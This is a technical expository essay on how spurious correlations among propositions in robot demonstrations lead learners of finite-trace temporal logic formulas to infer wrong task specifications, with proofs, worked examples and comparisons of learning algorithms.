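# Spurious correlations among propositions in demonstrations of temporal tasks

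## Demonstrations, propositions and temporal formulas

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a person performs a task, or steers a robot through it, and a program works out from the recordings what the robot should do. Most methods produce a policy, which maps each situation to an action, or a reward function, which scores situations. A smaller number produce a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. The formula states what every correct execution must contain and in what order, but does not specify the motions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains that an engineer can supply such a formula, directly or through a friendlier interface, or a program can learn it from examples of good behaviour. Learning suits people who are not logicians,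 such as the typical user in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), who knows what a delivery robot should do and can tell a good run from a bad one, but cannot write the task in temporal logic.

Examples can lead the program to infer the wrong formula, though. If every mug in the recordings is red, "pick up a mug" and "pick up something red" fit them equally well, and the program may write its formula in terms of colour. If the teacher happened to come through the same doorway at the start of each run, the formula may require going through that doorway first.

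### From the state of a robot to a trace

The smallest unit of these formulas is the atomic proposition, a statement that is true or false at each moment of an execution. Tumova and colleagues give examples such as "the robot is in the lab" and "there is a cup on the table". The truth of the second can change while the robot stands still.

A robot's raw state contains only joint angles, camera images and object positions, so the labelling function supplies the propositions. This function, L: S → 2^AP, takes a state and returns the propositions that are true there. Here S is the set of states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) usefully describes the function as a set of event detectors.

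The detectors can be simple geometric tests. For a table-setting task, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, tracked eight pieces of tableware with motion capture and counted a piece as placed when its pose was within fixed tolerances of its proper spot. Another proposition became false whenever a demonstrator's wrist came too close to the centrepiece. Researchers often assume that the labelling function is given and correct, but a trained detector introduces errors, such as responding to a colour instead of an object. With either kind of detector, someone has to list the propositions beforehand. The learner can build formulas only from the propositions on that list, and it can use any of them, including those irrelevant to the task.

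Applying L to each state of an execution produces a trace: a sequence π₀, π₁, …, πₙ in which πᵢ is the set of propositions that hold at step i. Everything the propositions do not cover drops out, including the path, the speed and the grip. What counts as one step is a convention. Tumova and colleagues begin a new step whenever the labels change, and mention reading the labels at fixed intervals as an alternative. (For the three operators defined below this makes no difference as long as the sampling misses no change, because repeating a step never alters whether a formula holds.)

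A positive demonstration is the trace of an execution that the teacher counts as correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) defines the learning problem with a set P of positive traces and a set N of negative traces, which show behaviour to avoid. In Roy and Huang's delivery example, the user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects a trace in which both happen at the same step, so P and N each contain one trace. Much of the work on robot tasks uses no negative traces. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses only positive demonstrations and assumes that all of them are acceptable.

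### Eventually, always, until

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for concurrent programs in 1977 and defined it over runs that never end. Demonstrations end, so they need a version of the logic for finite traces. Several groups had already used such a version when De Giacomo and Vardi took it up in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* and called it LTLf. Roy and Huang use the same rules for the operators. Let φ and ψ be formulas, i a step and n the last step of the trace.

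- F φ, "eventually φ", holds at step i if φ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- G φ, "always φ", holds at step i if φ holds at every step j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) have their usual meanings. A fourth temporal operator, X φ, means that φ holds at the next step. Of the three operators in the list, F and G are defined in terms of until, with F φ short for "true U φ" and G φ short for ¬F ¬φ.

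Take three propositions, m for "the gripper holds a mug", w for "at the sink" and s for "at the shelf", and this three-step trace:

{m}, {m, w}, {m, s}

The formula F w ("eventually w") holds if w appears in at least one step of the trace. The proposition w is missing at step 0 but present at step 1, so F w holds. In the trace {m}, {m}, {m, s}, w never appears, so F w fails. It doesn't matter that the robot might have gone to the sink a minute later, because the trace has ended.

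The formula G m ("always m") is true only if every set in the trace contains m, as all three do here. If the robot put the mug down for one step, the trace would be {m}, {w}, {m, s}, and G m would be false because m is missing at step 1.

The until formula ¬s U w holds on {m}, {m, w}, {m, s} because w holds at step 1 and s does not hold at step 0, the only earlier step. The visit to the shelf at step 2 does not affect the result. If the last two steps are swapped to give {m}, {m, s}, {m, w}, the formula fails because the robot visits the shelf at step 1, before it reaches the sink at step 2. The formula also fails on {m}, {m}, {m}, where the robot goes to neither place, because until requires its right-hand side to be true at some step. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) states that an execution satisfies ¬a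 U b exactly when b is true at some step and a is false at all earlier steps.

Besides ordering a and b, a clause ¬b U a implies F a, so the robot has to bring a about even if b never happens. If a already holds at step 0, the clause holds regardless of b, because there is no earlier step to check.

The last step alone can also determine whether a trace satisfies a formula. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, consider a delivery robot under the rule G (low → X charge), which requires the robot to charge at the step after every low-battery reading. A trace that ends with a low battery breaks the rule whatever happened earlier, because there is no next step in which to charge.

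### The conjunctive template

Operators can nest without limit, so a learner that searched all of LTL would face an enormous space. The 2018 paper by Shah and colleagues restricts it to formulas of the shape

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

and much of what follows uses this template. Each part is itself a conjunction, and each requirement in it is a clause.

φ_global consists of clauses G τ, for conditions that must never lapse, such as keeping clear of an obstacle. φ_eventual consists of clauses F ω, one for each subtask that the robot must complete. φ_order consists of precedence constraints ¬b U a, each of which forbids b until a has happened. In the full template a condition can precede a clause of the last two kinds (π → F ω), so that a subtask is compulsory only when π holds; the soup bowl matters only if there is soup. The running example needs no such conditions.

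The dinner table task uses all three parts of the template. The demonstrator's wrists must never enter the region around the centrepiece. Every piece the meal requires must end up in its place. The large plate must go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The template also includes the implied order, large plate before bowl, as a separate clause.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) includes a worked example with the formula (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ F p₂, which means reach p₁ first and then p₂. The clause F p₂ is necessary because the until clause guarantees p₁ but leaves p₂ optional.

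Once the propositions and the labelling function are fixed, the learner only has to choose clauses. Each added clause either shrinks the set of traces that satisfy the formula or leaves it unchanged.

### A mug, a sink and a shelf

The running example is a household robot that fetches a mug, takes it to the sink and then to the shelf. Five propositions are on its list:

- m: the gripper holds a mug
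- r: the gripper holds a red object
- d: at the doorway
- w: at the sink
- s: at the shelf

The teacher's intended formula is

F m ∧ F w ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U w)

Hold a mug at some point, visit the sink, visit the shelf, and do not visit the shelf before the sink. It is looser than the English sentence, since it does not require the mug to be in the gripper at the sink. A stricter teacher would add clauses for that; this one keeps the formula short. (F w is strictly redundant, because ¬s U w already contains it, but the template lists it anyway.)

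The teacher gives two demonstrations, D1 and D2. In both, the mug is red and the robot passes the doorway before doing anything else.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | {d} | {m, r} | {m, r, w} | {m, r, s} | | |
| D2 | ∅ | {d} | {m, r} | {m, r, w} | {m, r, w} | {m, r, s} |

In D1 the robot holds the mug from step 1, reaches the sink at step 2 and reaches the shelf at step 3. In D2 nothing on the list is true at step 1. The robot holds the mug from step 2, reaches the sink at step 3, stays there longer than in D1 and reaches the shelf at step 5. The intended formula holds in both traces, and s does not occur before the first w in either.

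Two clauses that the teacher never had in mind also hold in both demonstrations. The clause F r, "eventually hold a red object", holds because r is true at step 1 of D1 and step 2 of D2. The clause ¬w U d, "do not go to the sink until you have been at the doorway", holds in D1 because d is true at step 0, and in D2 because the robot is not at the sink at step 0 and is at the doorway at step 1.

Besides these two, other clauses also fit both demonstrations by accident. Five propositions give 5 possible clauses of the form G a, 5 of the form F a and 20 precedence constraints of the form ¬b U a. None of the G clauses holds in both demonstrations, but all 5 F clauses and 11 of the precedence constraints do. The teacher wants only 4 of these 16 clauses.

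### Spurious propositions and spurious clauses

A spurious proposition is one that fits every demonstration but is no part of what the teacher requires. In the example r and d are spurious. A spurious clause, likewise, is a clause that holds in every demonstration, or nearly every one, although the teacher does not require it. F r and ¬w U d are spurious clauses. A clause can be spurious even when all its propositions matter: ¬w U m, "hold a mug before going to the sink", also holds in D1 and D2 and is absent from the intended formula. The stricter teacher might well have wanted it, and could have recorded exactly the same two traces. Spuriousness is a relation between a clause and a teacher's intention, and the traces record only the teacher's behaviour. (In both traces m and r are true at exactly the same steps, so no formula over one can fit better than its twin over the other.)

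Spurious correlation is a different problem from noise, although the word "spurious" is sometimes used for both in the literature. Fahim and colleagues recount a test in which Neider and Gavran added an unconstrained proposition to their traces to imitate irrelevant signals, and their learners still found the correct formulas. An unconstrained proposition varies independently of the task, so with enough traces, most clauses about it are false in at least one. The mug, however, is always red, so more demonstrations with it would provide no evidence against F r.

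### Pursuing the wrong formula in a new scene

A formula with r in place of m describes D1 and D2 correctly. Problems arise when a machine acts on it in a different setting, which is much of the reason for learning a formula. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often give demonstrations in settings different from the one where the robot will work, and that learned policies and rewards are fragile when the setting changes. The system it presents learns the task as an automaton, a state machine that accepts the correct traces, and passes it to a planner for the new environment.

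Suppose the learner returned F r ∧ F w ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U w), and the new kitchen has a blue mug and a red sponge. A planner can satisfy this formula with the trace

{r}, {r, w}, {r, s}

in which the robot carries the sponge to the sink and then to the shelf. Every clause holds. F m fails, but F m is not in the formula. A planner with a proof of correctness offers no protection, because the proof concerns the formula it received, and a monitor that checks the run against the same formula will report success.

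A spurious clause added to the correct ones does a different kind of damage. If ¬w U d is added to the intended formula and the robot starts next to the sink, it has to go to the doorway and come back before it may begin. Shah and colleagues write that such surplus orderings "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". This is true in the sense that any execution that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the intended one. But ¬w U d implies F d, so if the doorway is shut off, no execution satisfies the formula, and the planner will report that a feasible task is impossible. Adding F r has the same effect in a kitchen without red objects.

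Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error against a reward, does not remove the need for a correct formula. Jackermeier and colleagues train a single policy to maximise the probability that its execution satisfies whatever formula it receives, including formulas absent from training. Under that objective, the sponge run counts as much as a run with a mug. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026), the controller receives its formula only at run time and ranks the movements that a learned policy proposes by how far each is likely to advance that formula. The quality of its results also depends on someone supplying the right formula.

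A recent experiment comes close to a real case. In *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model watched a video of a task and wrote formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. These formulas then served as the reward for a simulated robot arm. One task was to stand a peg upright. The benchmark counts the peg as upright even while the gripper holds it, but the formula drawn from the video also required the robot to let go and the peg to stay still. The trained policy had the peg upright at some moment in 59% of episodes and at the end in only 5%, compared with 98% and 47% under the benchmark's hand-written reward.

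The extra requirement only partly explains the falls. Atasever and colleagues trace them to a tolerance for "upright" that included angles at which the peg tips over, so the robot often let go too early. Arguably, a person who stands a peg on a table also means to let go of it, in which case the clause is not spurious and the benchmark is too lenient. Still, the policy followed a requirement that the benchmark did not contain, and did worse on the benchmark's own test as a result.

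## Why demonstrations cannot separate propositions that always occur together

When m (the gripper holds a mug) and r (it holds something red) always occur together, demonstrations cannot distinguish a formula containing m from the same formula with r in its place, whatever its length or depth. The proof also shows that some kinds of spurious clause can arise from a much weaker relation between two propositions than perfect agreement.

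### The substitution result

Let p and q be atomic propositions, and let π be a trace in which, at every step i, p ∈ πᵢ exactly when q ∈ πᵢ. If φ′ is formed from a formula φ by replacing one or more occurrences of p with q, then φ and φ′ have the same truth value at every step of π.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. It starts with single propositions and then shows, for each operator, that if the parts agree at every step, the whole formula does too.

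- If φ is p and φ′ is q, the two agree at every step by assumption. Any other single proposition stays as it was.
- If φ is ¬ψ, then φ′ is ¬ψ′. Since ψ and ψ′ agree at every step, so do their negations.
- If φ is ψ ∧ χ, both parts agree with their replacements at every step, so the conjunctions agree too.
- If φ is X ψ, its truth at step i depends on whether there is a step i + 1, which the swap does not affect, and on ψ at that step, where ψ and ψ′ agree.
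- If φ is ψ U χ and holds at step i, there is a step j ≥ i at which χ holds, with ψ true at every step from i up to j − 1. At those same steps χ′ and ψ′ hold, so ψ′ U χ′ holds at i. The argument runs equally well from φ′ back to φ.

The remaining operators (∨, →, F and G) are abbreviations for combinations of these. Applied at step 0, this result means that π satisfies φ exactly when it satisfies φ′. The same argument applies to every demonstration. The propositions must agree at every step because the truth of X and U formulas can depend on later steps. If two propositions match only at step 0, applying F to each can give formulas with different truth values.

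The proof does not require q to be a single proposition. *A Complete Axiom System for Propositional Interval Temporal Logic with Infinite Time* (2012) contains a similar result for a related logic of time intervals, also proved by induction on syntax, with formulas in place of both p and q.

A formula with k occurrences of p thus has 2^k versions that fit equally well, counting the original. Suppose a stricter teacher wants the mug in the gripper at both places and has in mind F(m ∧ w) ∧ F(m ∧ s). Here k = 2, so there are four versions. One of them is F(m ∧ w) ∧ F(r ∧ s), which means take a mug to the sink and something red to the shelf. Nobody would teach that task on purpose, but D1 and D2 satisfy it. (The number 2^k counts formulas as written. With an extra clause F m there would be eight, but only six would differ in meaning, because F(m ∧ w) already implies F m.)

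Compound expressions add more candidates. Wherever m and r agree, m ∧ r and m ∨ r have the same value as both of them, so each occurrence has four candidates and the stricter teacher's formula has 4² = 16 versions. Any other combination of m and r by "and", "or" and "not" that fits the demonstrations is equivalent to one of these four. The demonstrations contain only steps where both propositions are true and steps where neither is, so a combination that fits must be true at the first kind and false at the second. Blue mugs and red sponges never appear, so it can take either value for each, which makes four possibilities.

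The proof also holds whether the teacher labels the trace positive or negative. If the teacher adds a negative example in which the robot takes the same red mug to the shelf before the sink, m and r still agree at every step, so the example cannot distinguish the versions of the formula. An algorithm that scores formulas only by which traces satisfy them must give all the versions the same score. Choosing among them requires another criterion, such as a preference for short formulas.

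### When one proposition implies the other

Often the agreement runs in one direction only. Suppose the teacher records a third run, in which the robot first moves a red sponge out of the way:

{d}, {r}, {m, r}, {m, r, w}, {m, r, s}

At step 1 the gripper holds something red that is not a mug, so m and r no longer match. But m still implies r at every step of every demonstration, and both F r and F(r ∧ w) still hold. The run with the sponge rules out some spurious clauses, such as ¬r U m ("hold nothing red before you hold a mug"), but not the dangerous one.

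The general rule depends on where the proposition occurs in the formula. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call an occurrence positive if it is under an even number of negations, and negative otherwise. In ¬s U w, for example, w is positive and s is negative. Since ψ → χ abbreviates ¬ψ ∨ χ, everything to the left of the arrow is under an additional negation, which makes positive occurrences negative and negative ones positive.

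If p implies q at every step of a demonstration, and the demonstration satisfies φ, then it also satisfies φ′, the formula obtained by replacing p with q at positive occurrences (those under an even number of negations). The proof is the same induction as before, except that it shows "if φ holds, φ′ holds" instead of "φ and φ′ have the same truth value". The operators ∧, X and U preserve this implication, a negation reverses it, and a second negation restores it. *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) states the corresponding lemma for formulas in which only propositions are negated: if ψ entails ψ′, then the original formula entails the result of replacing ψ with ψ′. The lemma assumes that ψ entails ψ′ on every trace, but demonstrations show that p implies q only on the recorded traces, so the conclusion holds only for those traces.

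The two original demonstrations already contain several one-way relations. The robot holds the mug whenever it is at the sink or the shelf, so w implies m and s implies m. Replacing w with m in F w gives F m, which does not require the robot to visit the sink. Replacing w with m in ¬s U w gives ¬s U m, "do not go to the shelf until you hold a mug", which both demonstrations also satisfy. But replacing s with m in ¬s U w gives ¬m U w, which is false in both because the robot picks up the mug before it reaches the sink. At a negative occurrence, the replacement must imply the original to guarantee that the clause stays true. Both demonstrations therefore satisfy ¬w U d and ¬s U d as well as the accidental clause ¬m U d, "do not hold a mug until you have been at the doorway".

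The one-way rule preserves truth but not falsehood, so the version of φ with q may hold on a negative trace that violates φ. The learner can then reject that version. If the two propositions agree throughout the data, both versions have the same truth value on every trace, and the learner cannot reject one while keeping the other.

### Clauses with "eventually" and "always"

A bare "eventually" clause is weaker than either rule. F p and F q both fit if p and q each occur at some step in every demonstration, even if they never occur at the same step. In D1 the robot is at the doorway at the first step and at the shelf at the last, yet F d and F s both fit. A conjunction inside the F is stricter, because its propositions must hold at the same step. Both demonstrations satisfy F(m ∧ w), but neither satisfies F(d ∧ w), because the robot is never at the doorway and the sink at once.

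Propositions that never change in the demonstrations produce "always" clauses. Suppose the list had a sixth entry, l for "the kitchen light is on", and the teacher recorded everything with the light on. Then G l fits. So does F(m ∧ l), because m and m ∧ l have the same truth value at every step, so the substitution result applies. In a dark kitchen, G l is false at step 0, and the robot cannot make it true afterwards, even by switching on the light. Similarly, if l were false throughout the demonstrations, G ¬l would fit, provided that the learner's template allows a negation there.

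Demonstrations in which a proposition stays constant also don't determine which temporal formula applies to it. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, point out that the trace {p}, {p}, {p} fits G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p. If the trace had a fourth step without p, G p would fail but the other two would still hold.

### A red bowl and a blue mug

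Suppose a robot uses the learned formula in a kitchen with a red bowl and a blue mug, and the bowl is nearer. Only the clause about the object varies, and the rest of the task is still F w ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U w). A planner looks for the run that satisfies the formula with the least effort. The robot could handle only the mug ({m}, {m, w}, {m, s}) or only the bowl ({r}, {r, w}, {r, s}).

| Clause | What the robot does | Mug-only run satisfies it? | Bowl-only run satisfies it? | Verdict |
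|---|---|---|---|---|
| F m | picks up the mug and leaves the bowl | yes | no | as intended |
| F r | picks up the bowl and leaves the mug | no | yes | wrong |
| F m ∧ F r | picks up both, one after the other | no | no | too strict |
| F(m ∨ r) | picks up the bowl, because it is nearer | yes | yes | too loose |

The clause F r is both too strict and too loose, because it rules out some correct runs and allows some incorrect ones.

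F m ∧ F r requires the robot to take a detour here. The similar formula F(m ∧ r), "at some moment hold a red mug", makes the task impossible because the only mug is blue. The original demonstrations do not distinguish the two formulas.

The loose clause may be harder to catch, because whether it does harm depends on where the objects are. With the mug nearer, the robot would fetch the mug, and a tester watching that run would notice nothing wrong. There are also endless clauses of this kind, since F(m ∨ x) fits every demonstration whatever x is. When Shah and colleagues scored formulas in a simulated navigation task only by whether the demonstrations satisfied them, their learner tended to favour simple formulas that carried little information.

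Some correlations between propositions are harmless. Roy and Huang count two formulas as equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every trace that the environment allows. In a simulated taxi task, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually have the passenger aboard and later deliver" are equivalent because the taxi cannot deliver anyone it has not picked up. Such equivalences are common. In four simulated environments, their learner discarded about 300 candidates per run because they were equivalent to its current hypothesis there, compared with 12 to 20 per run on a different set of targets where any sequence of events could occur. Similarly, if every mug a robot ever encountered were red and nothing else were, F r and F m would be equivalent, and learning one instead of the other would do no harm. Correlations cause problems when they hold in the demonstrations but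 not where the robot works.

### How many rivals survive by chance

So far the ties have been exact, but a clause can also fit a handful of demonstrations by luck. Call any unwanted clause a rival, and let a be the probability that it holds in a randomly drawn correct demonstration. If the demonstrations are independent, the rival holds in all n of them with probability aⁿ. Among M such rivals, the expected number still standing is

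M · aⁿ

Independence between demonstrations is essential to this formula. The rivals need not be independent of one another for the average to be right, but if they are, and there are many of them, the actual number will usually be near it. (If they tend to hold or fail together, as ¬m U d and ¬w U d do, the average conceals cases where nearly all survive and cases where nearly all fall.)

With M = 1,000, the expected survivors, rounded to whole numbers, are:

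| a | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 810 | 349 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 980 | 904 | 605 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even in the best row, two demonstrations fail to rule out a quarter of the alternatives. In the running example, 26 of the 30 possible clauses were unwanted, and D1 and D2 failed to rule out 12 of them.

The expected number of remaining rivals drops below one once n exceeds ln M / ln(1/a). For a thousand rivals, this takes 10 demonstrations at a = 0.5, 66 at a = 0.9 and 688 at a = 0.99. The number of rivals matters far less than a. Roy and Huang's learner generated up to 5.1 million candidate formulas for its largest targets. If that many rivals each had a = 0.5, 23 independent demonstrations would be enough, only 13 more than for a thousand. A long list of propositions therefore requires few extra demonstrations, as long as the irrelevant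 ones vary freely.

In practice, rival formulas differ in a, the probability that a rival fits a given demonstration. If 990 rivals have a = 0.5 and 10 have a = 1, 20 demonstrations will eliminate almost all of the first group and none of the second. More demonstrations of the same kind rule out formulas that fit by coincidence but not those that rely on systematic correlations, so the formula that remains may look well supported exactly where it is wrong.

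For some rival formulas, a equals 1 no matter how the teacher varies the scene. Every run that satisfies F m also satisfies F(m ∨ r), so no correct demonstration can contradict the looser formula. The formula "true" is the extreme case, since every trace satisfies it. For this reason, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) call the problem of learning from positive examples alone ill-posed in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. They also cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no learner can be sure of identifying such formulas exactly from positive examples, even in the limit. By contrast, a single correct run with a blue mug and nothing red refutes F r.

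Random variation does not always lower the agreement probability a enough to be useful. Roy and Huang drew random traces, had a simulated teacher label them as acceptable or not, and compared the labels with those given by learned formulas. On sequences where each proposition was in effect a coin flip at each step, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, where walls, doors and keys constrain what can happen together, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected wrong formulas disagreed with the target on at most about 0.2% of random runs. A formula that agrees with the target with probability 0.998 per test has a 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 89% chance of passing 60 tests and a 55% chance of passing 300, so the result is about what this calculation predicts. The tests included unacceptable runs as well as acceptable ones, which makes them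 harder to pass than a set of positive demonstrations.

### Why repetition does not help

The exponent n counts independent draws, and a second recording of the same scene is hardly independent of the first. If the teacher uses one red mug throughout, then a = 1 for F r, and 1ⁿ = 1 for any number of demonstrations. The robot may take a slightly different path each time, but the labelling function discards the path, often leaving the same trace with some steps repeated.

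Suppose instead that the robot handles only one object in each kitchen, a mug, and that the mug is red in half of all kitchens. Fifty demonstrations in fifty different kitchens fail to rule out F r with probability 0.5⁵⁰, which is practically zero. Fifty demonstrations in one kitchen fail to rule it out with probability 0.5, because the teacher's choice of kitchen fixes the mug's color for all of them. With ten demonstrations in each of five kitchens, the probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

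The same arithmetic applies to the number of people who give the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues assume that demonstrations are independent, so their learner multiplies their probabilities. But their 71 demonstrations of table setting came from only six participants. If nine people in ten always follow some habit, such as putting one piece of cutlery down before another, the probability that it appears in all of 71 independent demonstrations is 0.9⁷¹, less than one in a thousand. The probability that it appears in every demonstration by six people is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

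## How learning algorithms choose between correlated propositions

A learning program must return a result even when several formulas fit the demonstrations equally well. For example, D1 and D2 both satisfy three candidates for the clause about the object: F m (hold a mug), F r (hold something red) and F m ∧ F r (do both, not necessarily at once). By the substitution result, a program that only checks which traces satisfy which formula cannot rank F m above F r. Every learner therefore needs a further rule, and the rules in use give different results.

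### Counting clauses

Shah and colleagues treat the choice as Bayesian inference. Their program takes demonstrations and a list of candidate subtasks, and returns a probability for each formula. The prior includes each possible "eventually" clause independently with probability 0.8, so before any demonstration a formula with F r is four times as probable as the same formula without it. ("Always" clauses get the same 0.8, while orderings have priors of their own.)

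The likelihood rewards formulas that demand more. N clauses can be true or false in 2^N combinations, which Shah and colleagues treat as equally probable. A formula that requires all N to be true earns credit proportional to 2^N from every demonstration that satisfies it, so each additional satisfied clause doubles the credit. After n demonstrations, the odds for F m ∧ F r over F m are

(0.8 / 0.2) · 2ⁿ = 4 · 2ⁿ

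Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores complexity and assigns the same value to every satisfied formula. The table shows the odds under both likelihoods, along with a prior of 0.2 for comparison.

| Likelihood | Prior for each clause | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles with each clause | 0.8 | 16 | 128 | 4,096 |
| doubles with each clause | 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 256 |
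| ignores complexity | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ignores complexity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A prior against extra clauses delays the result by only a few demonstrations with the doubling likelihood, but it completely determines the result with the other likelihood. F m alone and F r alone remain exactly tied in every row, though the tie is barely visible in the output. After five demonstrations with the published settings, and with the rest of the formula held fixed, F m ∧ F r has 98.5% of the probability, and F m alone and F r alone have about 0.8% each.

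Doubling the odds is hard to justify when propositions are correlated. If a teacher who doesn't care about colour would still satisfy F r in a fraction *a* of demonstrations, then seeing F r hold should multiply the odds that the teacher does care by 1/*a*. A factor of 2 is right when *a* = 0.5. When the only mug in the house is red, *a* = 1 and the factor should be 1, but the program still doubles the odds.

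The 2019 version of the method also accepts demonstrations labelled unacceptable, but they barely help here. Any run that violates the intended formula also violates the longer formula made by adding F r, so a negative demonstration can never contradict the longer one. Each negative demonstration does favour the shorter formula slightly. Because the shorter formula has four clauses and the longer has five, each one multiplies the odds for the longer formula by 30/31, so cancelling odds of 128 would take 148 negative demonstrations.

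### Taking the shortest formula

Another family of learners returns a smallest formula that fits. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) measures a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas. F m and F r each have size 2 (for F m, the subformulas are m and F m), and F m ∧ F r has size 5. The paper's program takes positive and negative traces and checks whether any formula of size 1 separates them. If none does, it tries size 2, and so on. For each check it uses a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a set of constraints.

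Suppose the teacher provides D1 and D2 and rejects a run in which the robot visits both places empty-handed:

{d}, {w}, {s}

No formula of size 1 works, because a bare proposition must hold at step 0 and D2 starts with the empty set. At size 2, only F m and F r accept both demonstrations and reject the third trace. The constraints are the same for m and r, so the answer depends on the order in which the solver tries values. A program that checked a list of formulas and stopped at the first fit would choose whichever proposition came first on the list. The search stops at size 2, so it never reaches the larger formula F m ∧ F r.

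The size rule eliminates two of the four candidate formulas. The mixed versions, such as mug to the sink and red thing to the shelf, have size 9 because they contain both m and r. The stricter teacher's formula, F(m ∧ w) ∧ F(m ∧ s), has size 8, but so does the incorrect version that replaces both occurrences of m with r.

Neider and Gavran state that they impose no preference among smallest formulas and leave the matter to future work. But their program can produce more distinct formulas after the first, so a user who asked for a second one here would see both F m and F r and could notice the tie.

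Minimal size is still the standard goal. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) and *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) both include it in the definition of the task. More recent programs give the user more control over the result. Fahim and colleagues let the user name critical propositions that the formula must contain, a constraint similar to those in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024). Naming m rules out F r, but only a user who already suspects that colour might interfere has a reason to name m.

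### Taking the strictest formula

With positive demonstrations alone, the shortest formula is uninformative, since "true" fits everything. Roy and colleagues' learner therefore takes positive traces and a size bound n, and returns a formula of size at most n that all the traces satisfy. No other formula within the bound that fits the traces accepts strictly fewer traces overall. The search starts from "true" and repeatedly replaces the current formula with a stricter one until the solver finds none.

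The bound determines what happens to the tie:

- With n = 2, F m and F r both qualify. Neither is stricter than the other, because some traces satisfy only the first and some only the second.
- With n = 3, neither qualifies. F G m has size 3, fits both demonstrations and is stricter than F m. On a finite trace it means that the robot still holds the mug at the last step. F G r does the same for colour.
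- With n = 4, F(m ∧ r) becomes available: at some moment, hold a red mug. No fitting formula of that size is stricter, so it is one of the possible answers.

The learner never returns F m ∧ F r, because that formula needs size 5 and the shorter, stricter F(m ∧ r) already fits. Once the bound allows F(m ∧ r), the learner can keep both propositions, but this formula makes the task impossible in a kitchen where the only mug is blue. Raising n to 3 also introduces another accidental pattern, F G m, which a robot would violate by putting the mug down on the shelf.

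Roy and colleagues set the bound at 10 in their experiments, which allows many coincidences. From simulated drone flights, the learner produced G(x₂ → x₃), meaning that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This could result from how the aircraft turns or from how the controller flies it, and positive traces can't distinguish between the two.

In practice, the learned formulas may also be less strict than the definition requires. To make the faster of their two programs practical, Roy and colleagues capped the length of the traces it uses to compare formulas, so it no longer guarantees strictness. Given 10,000 positive traces for each of 12 standard patterns, the program found a formula at least as strict as the true one for five of them.

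### Comparing with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use a model of the environment to estimate how surprising it is that a formula holds. For each candidate they compute the probability that a robot choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy it. They then apply the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming nothing about the teacher's behaviour beyond how often it satisfies the formula. The likelihood of a satisfying demonstration becomes its probability under random actions divided by the formula's random success rate. The numerator is the same for every formula and cancels. If all n demonstrations satisfy both clauses, the odds for F m over F r are

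(random rate of F r / random rate of F m)ⁿ

Suppose a robot picks up one of ten objects in a kitchen at random. The only mug is red, and so are two other objects. The robot satisfies F m with probability 0.1 and F r with probability 0.3, so n demonstrations of picking up the mug favor F m by a factor of 3ⁿ, or 243 to 1 after five demonstrations. This correctly identifies F m without a demonstration involving a blue mug, because the probabilities contain information about the scene that the traces lack.

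In a different kitchen, four of the ten objects are mugs, and the only red object is one of those mugs. The teacher uses it in every demonstration. F r has a random rate of 0.1, against 0.4 for mugs, so it is favoured by a factor of 4ⁿ after n demonstrations, or 1,024 to 1 after five. If the teacher picked a mug at random each time, the red one would come up five times in a row with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. The inference is sound on that assumption, but it goes wrong if the teacher has a favourite mug.

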